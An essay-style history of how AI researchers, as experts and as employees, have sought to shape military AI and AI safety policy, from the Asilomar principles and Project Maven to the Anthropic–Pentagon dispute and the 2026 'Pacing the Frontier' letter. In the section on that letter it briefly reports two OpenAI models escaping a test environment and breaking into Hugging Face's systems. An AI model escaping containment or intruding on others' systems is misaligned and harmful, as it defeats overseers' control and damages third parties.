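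In January 2017 the institute held another conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to set safety standards for genetic engineering. The 2017 conference produced the Asilomar AI Principles, one of which opposes an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. More than 5,700 people have signed them, and other groups soon published over a dozen sets of their own. Another open letter on autonomous weapons, addressed to the United Nations, followed in 2017. More than 5,200 signatories of a 2018 pledge agreed that the decision to kill a person should never be left to a machine.

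Some researchers did more than sign statements. In April 2018, 50 of them announced that they would not collaborate with any part of KAIST, a South Korean technical university, because they feared that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with the arms company Hanwha Systems. KAIST soon said that it would not work on such weapons. The threat worked partly because a university needs foreign colleagues more than a defence ministry does.

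Kerstin Vignard, then at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, wrote in *Manifestos and open letters: Back to the future?* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2018) that "statements of alarm are not enough." She wanted more scientists and company representatives to take part in the UN discussions on autonomous weapons, where every national delegation already brought expertise in arms control. Rabinowitch had faced much the same choice in 1959 between rousing the public and earning the trust of governments. Pugwash chose to earn governments' trust, while the AI researchers had so far put most of their effort into public statements.

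Geist (2016) had already recommended something closer to Pugwash. He argued that a military AI race was well under way and that a ban on autonomous weapons would miss some of the riskiest uses of AI, in which the system does not select and attack its own targets. A program that advises commanders whether an apparent missile attack is real would be an example. Geist wanted AI researchers to monitor new weapons technology and lay the groundwork for Track II diplomacy.

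### Leo Szilard's early warnings

In an early attempt to learn from the nuclear scientists, Katja Grace examined the story of Leo Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who later signed the Franck Report, had become a standard example of someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and successfully reduced the risk.

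Szilard predicted a great deal correctly. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's conclusions, he foresaw that physicists could set off a nuclear chain reaction, that a bomb based on such a reaction would be far more powerful than any existing explosive, and that such weapons could matter in the conflict with Germany. His attempts to act on these predictions were much less successful.

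In 1934 Szilard secretly patented the chain reaction. Patents normally make an invention public, so in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* Grace asked Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, how Szilard had expected this one to help. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, notes that Szilard offered the patent to the British War Office to keep it secret. Grace was unsure whether he wanted to hide the idea or interest the military in it, and concluded that the patent did neither.

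Szilard then persuaded physicists to withhold sensitive results from publication. This worked better, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined to suppress a paper on the neutrons released when a uranium atom splits. According to MIRI, the paper led several powers to start weapons programmes. Sixteen years later Joliot-Curie worked with Russell on the manifesto against the hydrogen bomb. Szilard's campaign for secrecy probably slowed the German project somewhat, but it fell far behind the American one for other reasons.

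The best-known episode is the letter Szilard and Einstein prepared in 1939, which alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb. Roosevelt then set up an advisory committee on uranium, but Grace found no sign that this committee caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

The case is therefore poor evidence that one scientist's early warning can make a large difference. It also shows a danger in warning governments. Szilard wanted Roosevelt to take the bomb seriously because Germany might build one, so if he had fully succeeded, the United States would have had the bomb earlier. A researcher who tells a defence ministry that AI could decide the next war runs a similar risk. Grace's conclusions are tentative, and MIRI published them with a note that nobody had independently vetted them.

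Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, was similarly cautious about such comparisons when he wrote about the bomb's development for people interested in AI (Ord, 2022). He compared the history to another traveller's account of a nearby country, which can alert readers to dangers and strategies they might have missed but is not a map of their own route.

### Maas's case for organised experts

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar then at the University of Copenhagen, was more interested in what a group of experts could do. His *Two Lessons from Nuclear Arms Control* (2018) challenged two common beliefs about military AI: that an arms race is inevitable, and that states will ignore calls for restraint when they think restraint is against their interests. He answered the first by arguing that states had slowed, redirected or averted nuclear races. On the second, he drew on Adler to argue that a small community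 of experts can "catalyze arms control" if it mobilises in the right way.

He thought such a community could curb vertical proliferation, the growth or improvement of arsenals in countries that already have the weapons. The ABM Treaty supports this only for interceptors, since the build-up of offensive weapons continued after 1972.

The word "catalyse" fits, since a catalyst speeds up a reaction between ingredients that are already there. In 1972 these included Soviet doubts about the technology, rough equality between the two arsenals and leaders who wanted an agreement. On this reading, experts may help governments that have other reasons to accept limits, but there is much less evidence that they can create those reasons when governments see none.

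Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, added a lesson about accidents. Some technologies are so complicated, and their parts affect one another so quickly, that serious accidents are bound to happen even when everyone follows the rules. The sociologist Charles Perrow called these "normal accidents". Maas expected many military uses of AI to remain prone to them, so he considered promises of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate.

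This is a problem for his hopes about experts. Human control is one of the main demands of the campaign against autonomous weapons, and it has helped people with different concerns work together. If Maas is right about accidents, the experts could win the policy they most easily agree on and still leave much of the danger in place.

Haydn Belfield, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, cited doubts from Maas and the strategist Kenneth Payne that experts on military AI yet agreed on enough to repeat the role of the ABM scientists. Those scientists had spent years working out a theory of stability before they tried to persuade Moscow, and the theory explained why limits would make each superpower safer. The AI researchers had thousands of signatures but no equally developed argument to offer a general who expected his own country's autonomous weapons to be the best.

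### Belfield's five conditions

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) applied Cross's five conditions for expert influence to AI researchers. He thought all five were then broadly favourable, and considered how long each would last.

| Condition | Verdict in 2020 | Expected future |
|---|---|---|
| The issue is uncertain and politically prominent | Met: AI raises new and complex problems | Novelty fades, but the problems stay complex and prominent |
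| Experts have access to decision-makers and can anticipate other players | Met, in companies as well as governments | Access continues; foresight is uncertain |
| The experts' data and goals suit existing institutions | Met: there are respected data on such things as bias and error rates | Data improve, except on the harm from autonomous weapons |
| Experts act early or while the question is still technical | Met: activism in 2015 helped set the terms of debate | Terms become fixed, and the issue may become more political |
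| Experts are credible and more cohesive than their rivals | Largely met | Credibility lasts; cohesion is uncertain, above all on military work |

He concluded that the opportunity for influence might be shrinking but was unlikely to disappear. The subject would become less new and more entangled with ordinary politics, but technical breakthroughs would keep raising new problems on which governments needed advice. He called cohesion a key research question because a rival network that favoured working with the armed forces might be more united.

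His most impressive examples of influence come from civilian policy. The European Commission appointed a group of 52 experts from universities, companies and civil society to advise it on AI, and they wrote ethics guidelines and policy recommendations. The commissioner Margrethe Vestager strongly indicated that the coming EU law would build on this work. AI researchers and their allies had also contributed to more than 30 national and international AI strategies. In these cases, governments had asked for advice on questions they had not settled, as Haas's theory would predict. But a strategy document commits a government to little, and the EU law had not yet been passed.

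The second verdict seems generous when applied to weapons. Belfield credited the community with anticipating how national delegations would behave in the UN talks, but two years earlier Vignard was still asking for more scientists to take part in them. The campaign may have had good access to friendly diplomats but little to the military planners whose opinions would decide the matter.

The third and fourth conditions are also hard to meet together. Experts are most persuasive when they have numbers and act early, but they can have few numbers on the civilian harm from autonomous weapons until armies have used them. By then some armed forces will depend on the weapons and resist giving them up. The ABM scientists avoided this problem because they could calculate the effects of a defence before anyone had built it.

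The people Belfield had in mind probably also did not all belong to an epistemic community in Haas's sense. He included students, campaigners, NGO staff and some technology workers as well as researchers. By his count, about 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed the 2015 weapons letter, a small minority of all signatories. A coalition like this resembles an advocacy network with a group of experts inside it. That does not necessarily make it less effective, but the conditions Cross drew from studies of experts may not predict its success.

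Belfield also attributed the community's success to the power of AI specialists as employees whom companies could not easily replace.

### Agreeing on policy without agreeing on theory

Researchers who worried about AI were already dividing into two camps. One focused on present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance. The other was more concerned with what much more capable systems might do in later decades, including threatening humanity's survival. In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Stix and Maas feared that public quarrels between the two camps would lead politicians to treat them as rival interest groups.

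Their solution was an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law in which people support the same decision for different reasons and set aside the argument about those reasons. It is useful when the disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. For example, the states that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights could accept a common list of rights without agreeing on where rights come from. Similarly, a researcher who fears biased hiring software and one who fears losing control of a future system could both support requiring developers to test their systems before release.

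Stix and Maas supported the proposal with three historical cases. Nanotechnologists quarreled in public in the early 2000s, most famously in a 2003 debate between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, and the press presented an uncertain field as two irreconcilable sides. The biologists at Asilomar in 1975, by contrast, agreed on shared standards and encouraged a serious public discussion of genetic engineering. In the campaign against anti-ballistic missiles, experts maintained broad agreement on concrete goals and built links with both policymakers and Soviet scientists.

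The ABM case partly supports the proposal, since scientists and strategists with different long-term aims worked for the same next step. But their agreement had broken down by 1969, and the treaty came three years later anyway. By then officials were using the theory of stability themselves, so a united front may matter most before a government has chosen its approach.

Stix and Maas also believed the timing was urgent. They described a "closing window of opportunity" in which public perceptions and the positions of interested groups were still flexible. They warned that other expert communities might organise faster around less helpful ideas, such as an AI arms race between nations.

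However, two camps that agree not to discuss theory can easily support a general call for testing and then disagree over which dangers to test for, because that choice depends on theory. The ABM experts focused on something narrower, a particular kind of weapon whose deployment governments could stop.

All of this work came from a small circle. Belfield thanked Maas for comments on his paper, and by 2021 Maas was at the same Cambridge centre. Belfield, like Stix and Maas, relied on Adler's 1992 article for the ABM case, and Stix and Maas presented the experts' success with little mention of the doubts about it. Several papers therefore repeat one interpretation of the ABM case, much as several Pugwash writers repeat one account of the test ban. Martin's reassessment of the evidence appeared only in 2022.

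### The campaign against autonomous weapons at the UN

The autonomous weapons campaign is the closest test of these hopes so far, because scientists asked governments directly for an arms control treaty. It began before the scientists' letters, when a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in early 2013. Late that year, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, agreed to consider the subject. Informal talks started in 2014 and moved to a formal group of government experts in 2017.

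The 2015 letter therefore cannot have put the issue on the UN's agenda. Individual researchers could have done so earlier, since the roboticist Noel Sharkey and others had founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. The letter may have helped turn the informal talks into formal ones, which would be consistent with the dates. Belfield credits AI researchers and their allies with a key role in establishing the talks, but names no government that changed its position because of a letter.

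The talks have since produced much agreement but no treaty. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, the government experts had reached consensus on elements of a possible agreement, but not on whether it would be binding. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year. In October, 163 states had supported a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations.

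The conference ended in Geneva after four in the morning on 21 November. States gave the expert group two more years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

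The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. Tegmark, who had helped to organise the 2015 letter, complained in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that states thought it enough "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Nakamitsu is right that states had never before agreed to draft an instrument. But they agreed only by postponing the question that divided them most, and the mandate does not oblige any state to stop building autonomous weapons in the meantime.

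The obstacle to a treaty is the convention's consensus rule, which lets any one of its 128 members block a decision. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries favour binding rules, with the United States, Russia and Israel among those against. The scientists and their allies, who include the Red Cross and the Pope, could persuade many more governments and still not get a treaty.

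The ABM scientists needed only two governments to agree. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, count this as one reason Cold War agreements were feasible. They also find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable to the armed forces. Missile defence in 1972 was expensive and might well have failed. Autonomous weapons look far more useful to armies that are short of soldiers or face an enemy who can jam radio links to remotely controlled drones.

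Verification is harder too. Satellites could photograph ABM sites, but the difference between a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may lie entirely in the software. Anews notes that even after an attack, public information does not always show how far people were involved. Lamberth and Scharre suggest intrusive inspections, restrictions on computing hardware, and limits on features that outsiders can observe, such as a weapon's size. They think rules for some military uses of AI could work under the right conditions, and point to the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which prohibits weapons designed to blind people permanently but sets no technical limit on the laser. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) likewise finds AI poorly suited to treaties on capabilities that states can define and monitor, and recommends seeking restraint before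 a technology is in military use.

This leaves technical work that AI researchers are well placed to do. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that existing frameworks fail to distinguish weapons that use modern AI from other autonomous weapons, even though AI brings its own risks. It proposes a definition based on how such weapons behave and calls for researchers to be involved at every stage of regulation. Evidently, people in the field still thought the talks needed more AI researchers seven years after Vignard's article.

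Some campaigners still draw directly on the nuclear scientists. The Potsdam Call on autonomous weapons, reprinted with its 34 signatories in CircleID's *The Potsdam Call on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, recalls the Russell–Einstein Manifesto eighty years after Hiroshima. Like the call, the manifesto followed years of fruitless talks between governments, and the partial test ban came eight years later. That offers campaigners some encouragement, although the governments that matter most on autonomous weapons have already heard the scientists' case many times.

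If the group fails again in 2028, supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. In 2020, Belfield thought the campaign's prospects resembled those of the mine and cluster munition campaigns at a similar stage. The resulting treaties have changed the behaviour of many armies, but the United States, Russia and Israel never joined either.

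## AI researchers as employees, 2018–2026

A company that ignores its researchers may lose them to a rival, whereas a government can ignore an expert's advice with little consequence. In 2019 Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, said that the best thing AI researchers could do about work they disliked was to "vote with their feet", because they were in short supply. Belfield opened his 2020 paper with that remark. He treated AI researchers both as an epistemic community and as employees who could withhold their labour and, like a trade union, win a dispute without persuading managers that they were right.

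### Bargaining power and the employees' veto

Bargaining power is employees' ability to inflict losses on an employer that refuses their demands, and to withstand their own losses from the refusal. Belfield assessed AI researchers' bargaining power using five factors from a 2010 study of unions and employers by Dau-Schmidt and Ellis, and found that four favoured the researchers.

Belfield argued that employees' leverage depended partly on their company's product. A car maker can stockpile cars to sell during a strike, but an online service needs constant maintenance. Bad publicity can also do more harm to a company that serves the public than to one with a few large clients, so Belfield expected Google to be more sensitive to public opinion than Palantir, a data-analysis company.

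AI companies' dependence on highly skilled people also helped, because the companies could not easily find substitutes or carry on with only a few staff. High pay suggested that demand for these workers exceeded supply. The New York Times reported in 2018 that specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and shares. But nobody knew how scarce they were, and estimates of the talent pool ranged from 22,400 to 300,000. Researchers also seemed willing to act together. In a small British survey, 16 per cent of people in AI had left a company because they thought its products might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers.

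Low union membership weakened technology workers' bargaining position, as did non-disclosure agreements, which limited what many of them could say in public, even after they left. Good salaries partly offset this, because people with savings and other job offers can afford to quit.

Belfield thought AI researchers' future influence depended mainly on whether talent stayed scarce and whether they stayed united. Universities were training more people, which would weaken researchers' position unless demand grew as fast. A larger field might also be less united, since the newcomers would not have spent years meeting at the same few conferences.

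In an appendix, Belfield applied the political scientist George Tsebelis's concept of a "veto player" to military work. A veto player is someone whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. When Belfield wrote, few prominent American AI organisations did research on autonomous weapons. The government wanted more of them to do so, as did managers at several of the organisations. The government and managers seem to have thought that only they had to agree, but employees turned out to be a third veto player. According to Tsebelis, change becomes harder when there are more veto players, when they want different things and when each is more united internally.

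However, a veto can only block changes. It can help employees who object to a new contract, but not people who want a new law or treaty. The argument also holds only if the government needs a particular company. If four companies can do the job, employees may keep their own employer out of it, but the government can still hire one of the others.

### Project Maven and the KAIST boycott

In March 2018 the public learned that Google was working on Project Maven, a Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse aerial surveillance images. In April about 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the work and promise never to build technology for war. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles, including a pledge not to design weapons. In October it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a large cloud computing contract with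 the same department.

The Google employees' protest is still the clearest victory employees have won over a company's use of AI. They got most of what they asked for within about two months. ETV Bharat's *Google And OpenAI Employees Back Anthropic In Pentagon Blacklist Legal Battle* (2026) reports that the protest gathered nearly 4,000 signatures and that Amazon and Microsoft took over the project. The Pentagon therefore lost much less than Google's managers did. Belfield claimed only that the activism had temporarily paused, "and perhaps lastingly complicated", relations between the American military and technology companies.

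In August 2018 Google employees learned of Dragonfly, a secret company project to build a censored search engine for China, and had to organise another letter. Two of them wrote anonymously that opposing one dubious project after another amounted to "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". In November about 20,000 employees and contractors joined a one-day walkout over sexual harassment, which helped end forced arbitration for full-time staff. Employee letters at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce, written during an argument over work for American immigration agencies, had less obvious results.

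The researchers who threatened to boycott the Korean university KAIST in April 2018 were not its employees, so they could withhold only their collaboration, which would have been a small sacrifice. It is unclear what they changed, because KAIST said it would not work on autonomous weapons but may never have intended to. Its partner, Hanwha Systems, also remained free to hire its own engineers, much as the weapons laboratories had continued working on SDI without the physicists who refused SDI money.

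### "Right to Warn" and the former employees of OpenAI

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter claiming a "right to warn" the public about advanced AI. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, and The Hill reports that six stayed anonymous. The signatories asked companies not to make agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to support "a culture of open criticism". They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account.

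The letter tried to remove one of the obstacles Belfield had identified. A few weeks earlier, journalists had revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI apologised and said it would not enforce those promises. Because it did this before the letter appeared, the credit belongs to the press and its sources. Platformer complained, fairly, that the signatories accused their employers of recklessness but gave few details, although people bound by confidentiality agreements cannot easily provide them.

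A 2025 California law met part of the demand. It protects certain employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, if they report a catastrophic danger. The letter may have helped, but many other groups had campaigned for such rules.

Some former OpenAI employees appealed to the state more directly. In April 2025 twelve of them asked a federal judge to let them comment on Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and their brief accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots. Less than two weeks later several of them joined a public letter against OpenAI's plan for a for-profit structure, as Fortune reported. In May OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have opposed the plan. The former employees had no labour to withhold, but they could help a court or an attorney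 general because of what they knew, which makes them more like Haas's experts than like workers on strike.

### Google drops its weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles the list of uses it had promised not to pursue, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Hassabis, who by then led AI research for the whole company, co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security.

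Employees had won the pledge in 2018 but had no way to enforce it. It was company policy, not a term of their contracts, so Google could change it without asking them. Google had also shown it was willing to lose staff. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 workers, by the protesters' count, after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government.

Dropping the pledge in February 2025 also weakened the employees' veto. An employee who objected to a weapons project could no longer ask managers to keep their word, and instead had to persuade them to give up a project the company's rules allowed.

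### Employees in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic wanted its contract with the Defense Department to rule out using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, but the Trump administration insisted on "all lawful use". In early 2026 Anthropic's leaders themselves refused these terms, and the government responded by cancelling the company's contracts and designating it a supply-chain risk, a label intended for foreign threats to military systems.

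Employees of Anthropic's competitors supported it. More than 100 of Google's AI staff asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same two limits, according to The Decoder. A second letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", called on the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing both uses, as Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported. The letter had more than 200 signatures on 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and nearly 900 by 10 March, according to Fortune (2026).

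OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. ETV Bharat writes that OpenAI apparently accepted terms Anthropic had declined. OpenAI maintained that its contract contained similar limits, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the deal, but it remained in place.

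Anthropic sued in March, and nearly 50 Google and OpenAI employees, including Dean, filed a brief supporting it. *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they signed in a personal capacity. The employees argued that the Pentagon could have cancelled the contract and hired another company, and that punishing Anthropic would discourage open discussion of AI's risks. They also told the court that, in their technical opinion, the best current systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting". In giving that opinion they acted as expert advisers, though their jobs made the brief newsworthy.

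On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had acted illegally. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that her reasons concerned punishment for criticising the government, not the reliability of AI weapons. Free speech groups and former military leaders had also filed briefs against the designation, so it is hard to say whether the employees' brief influenced the ruling.

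In a second case, which Anthropic had brought over a different rule, a divided appeals court sided with the Pentagon on 25 September, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company asked the court to reconsider, warning that the decision would expose American companies to punishment whenever they refused a Pentagon demand.

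Belfield's veto argument did not allow for a government that retaliates. The Pentagon found another supplier almost at once and tried to make Anthropic's refusal very expensive. There is also little sign that Anthropic's own staff forced the company to refuse, since accounts of the dispute centre on Amodei. He may have expected many of his researchers to object if he gave in, but that is a guess. The employees' letter circulated at two companies and drew fewer than a third as many signatures as the Maven letter had drawn at one, although it had only a short time to collect them before OpenAI signed with the Pentagon.

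### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request to the United States government. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The statement warned that leading companies believed they were close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the government to "support an international effort" to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing that work.

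The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), when it had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed. The list soon passed 1,200 signatures.

The signatories were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that many of those he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. The blogger Zvi, who supported the letter, admired in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* how its wording made it easy to sign. The letter separated preparing the tools from using them, spoke of "pacing" instead of the "pause" of earlier campaigns, and did not spell out how bad the worst outcome might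 be. This approach is close to the incompletely theorized agreement that Stix and Maas had recommended in 2021, and it has the same drawback. People who agree that the tools should exist may still disagree about when to use them.

Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the statement. Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied by the time *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) was published. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that his company had helped shape the wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow development, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026).

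The letter is therefore weak evidence of employees' bargaining power. They neither made demands of their employers nor threatened to stop work, and at least one employer had helped to write the request. In this respect, the letter was more like a joint position of the industry's leaders and staff than the Maven letter was.

The signatures may still have been sincere. Some signatories added comments much stronger than anything in the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that builds better AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wrote that survival required coordination to slow the race. Nearly a quarter of the original signatories withheld their names, compared with almost half of those who signed "Right to Warn". Signing by name was probably easier when senior managers had also signed.

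### How Washington answered

The Trump administration was already holding back some models when the letter appeared. Nolan reports that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The government could evidently slow a company down, but it did so with few published rules, whereas the employees wanted an international system.

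The White House gave its clearest replies in September, after Amodei had called for a slower pace in an essay. Trump wrote that a "sick conspiracy" against AI pleased only China. His adviser David Sacks told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down, according to The Tribune's *"If they can't do it, step aside," Trump's tech advisor David Sacks*. Sacks also rejected suspending competition law to let the companies coordinate. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, likewise said that a company worried about its own technology could stop. But he thought it essential to talk to China about shared risks, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026) reports, and on that point he was closer to the employees.

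Sacks and Kratsios were right that the companies could do something on their own, especially since some of the signatories ran them. In November Anthropic delayed training a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. But Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies were rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. A company that believes this will be reluctant to wait much longer unless its rivals wait too, which is why the employees went to the government.

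The president's advisers disagreed about how much to oversee AI companies. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, often pressed for more scrutiny. Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia urged Trump to leave the industry mostly alone. In May Sacks had persuaded him to scrap an order for extended government review of new models, though Trump later signed a weaker version. Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk also stalled a plan for an industry-funded regulator. More than 60 of Zuckerberg's employees, including his chief scientist, had signed the letter, but Zuckerberg spoke to the president directly.

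Congress became more receptive after the November elections gave Democrats control of both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new cross-party group on AI safety with more than two dozen House members. It also reports that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. That use of AI was the danger the employees had emphasised. However, more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, so politicians had good reasons to act even without a letter from researchers. The bill was still a draft at the start of December.

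### Are researchers still scarce and united?

The most sought-after researchers became scarcer after Belfield wrote. In 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such offers show how much a company will pay for a few famous people, but they are weak evidence of how easily it could replace an ordinary engineer.

Employees have also shown how powerful they can be when nearly all of them act together. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The employees' threat was far stronger than any made in the campaigns over weapons or safety. It also suited their financial interests, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion.

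Shares complicate Belfield's account of the costs of refusal. An employee whose wealth depends on the company's value has a reason not to damage it, and one who is waiting for shares to vest loses money by leaving. Once employees can sell their shares, they may have enough money to resign without hardship. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026, the largest in history, will probably have both effects. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left the company in September, pledged to donate his equity, as Zvi noted that month in *AI #195*. Few of his former colleagues are likely to do the same.

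Researchers at rival companies now sign the same letters, which was rare in 2018. But almost half the signatures on the July letter came from Anthropic, and the agreement behind it was already under strain by the autumn. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates about the companies' unreleased models. Some thought researchers could find a way to control these models, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases.

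Automation may matter more than any of this. Belfield worried that a growing supply of graduates would weaken researchers' position, but did not discuss software that could do the graduates' work. By June 2026 Anthropic was claiming, based on its own figures, that Claude wrote the large majority of the code added to the company's codebase. This doesn't measure the share of labour automated, because people still have to decide what to build and whether the result is any good. Those who do the remaining work may become more valuable for a while. But a company that can run for a month with a small crew has less to fear from a walkout, particularly if its models keep working.

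The companies still need people who can make those models safe. Mills's sources said that researchers had not found technical ways to control the most advanced ones. If the people working on that problem resigned en masse, the companies would have a hard time explaining it to shareholders or Congress. These researchers' leverage would shrink if AI systems learned to do safety research too.

On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. He worried that AI could begin to improve itself beyond human control. The delay would also keep companies dependent on their human researchers a little longer.

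## Scientists' dialogues and advisory panels on AI, 2023–2026

The company employees who wrote to Washington in July 2026 asked their own government to start an international effort. A smaller group of scientists, mostly from universities, had been meeting Chinese colleagues since 2023, hoping to do for AI what Pugwash had done for nuclear weapons. Others joined panels that governments had set up to assess the evidence, or signed public appeals. In September 2026 the United States and China announced their own dialogue on AI, which raises the question of whether the scientists helped bring it about.

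### A new Pugwash

In July 2023, Anne-Marie Slaughter and Fadi Chehadé called in Project Syndicate for "a new Pugwash Movement" devoted to AI. Slaughter had directed policy planning at the US State Department, and Chehadé had run the body that coordinates the internet's domain names. They wanted scientists, technologists, philosophers, ethicists and humanitarians from every continent to agree on a framework for governing AI. They thought it would have a head start because it could draw on documents such as the OECD's AI Principles and the European Union's ethics guidelines.

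This project was much broader than the original Pugwash, which had dealt mainly with one kind of weapon and valued the trust of governments over public attention. Slaughter and Chehadé wanted a framework with support "at the local, national, and global levels", which would need a public campaign. They counted scores of existing initiatives, so the field already had plenty of principles. But none of the documents they listed gave the United States and China a reason to accept a particular limit, the way the case against missile defence had given the superpowers one.

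### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

A closer imitation of Pugwash began in October 2023, when four computer scientists convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The others were Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who had helped to announce the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, and Zhang Ya-Qin, also of Tsinghua, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

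About twenty people signed the first statement, but only four worked at Chinese institutions, according to the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. The signatories asked governments to prevent the worst outcomes and "rein in reckless competition", according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, an announcement from CHAI, Russell's research centre.

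The Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues, started inside FAR.AI, an American research non-profit, and became independent in late 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The web page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* says the forum takes no money from corporate AI labs but does not say who funds it. Refusing that money should spare the forum the kind of embarrassment that Cyrus Eaton caused Pugwash, but it does not exclude AI developers from other roles. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models, was one of the local partners that helped host the meetings.

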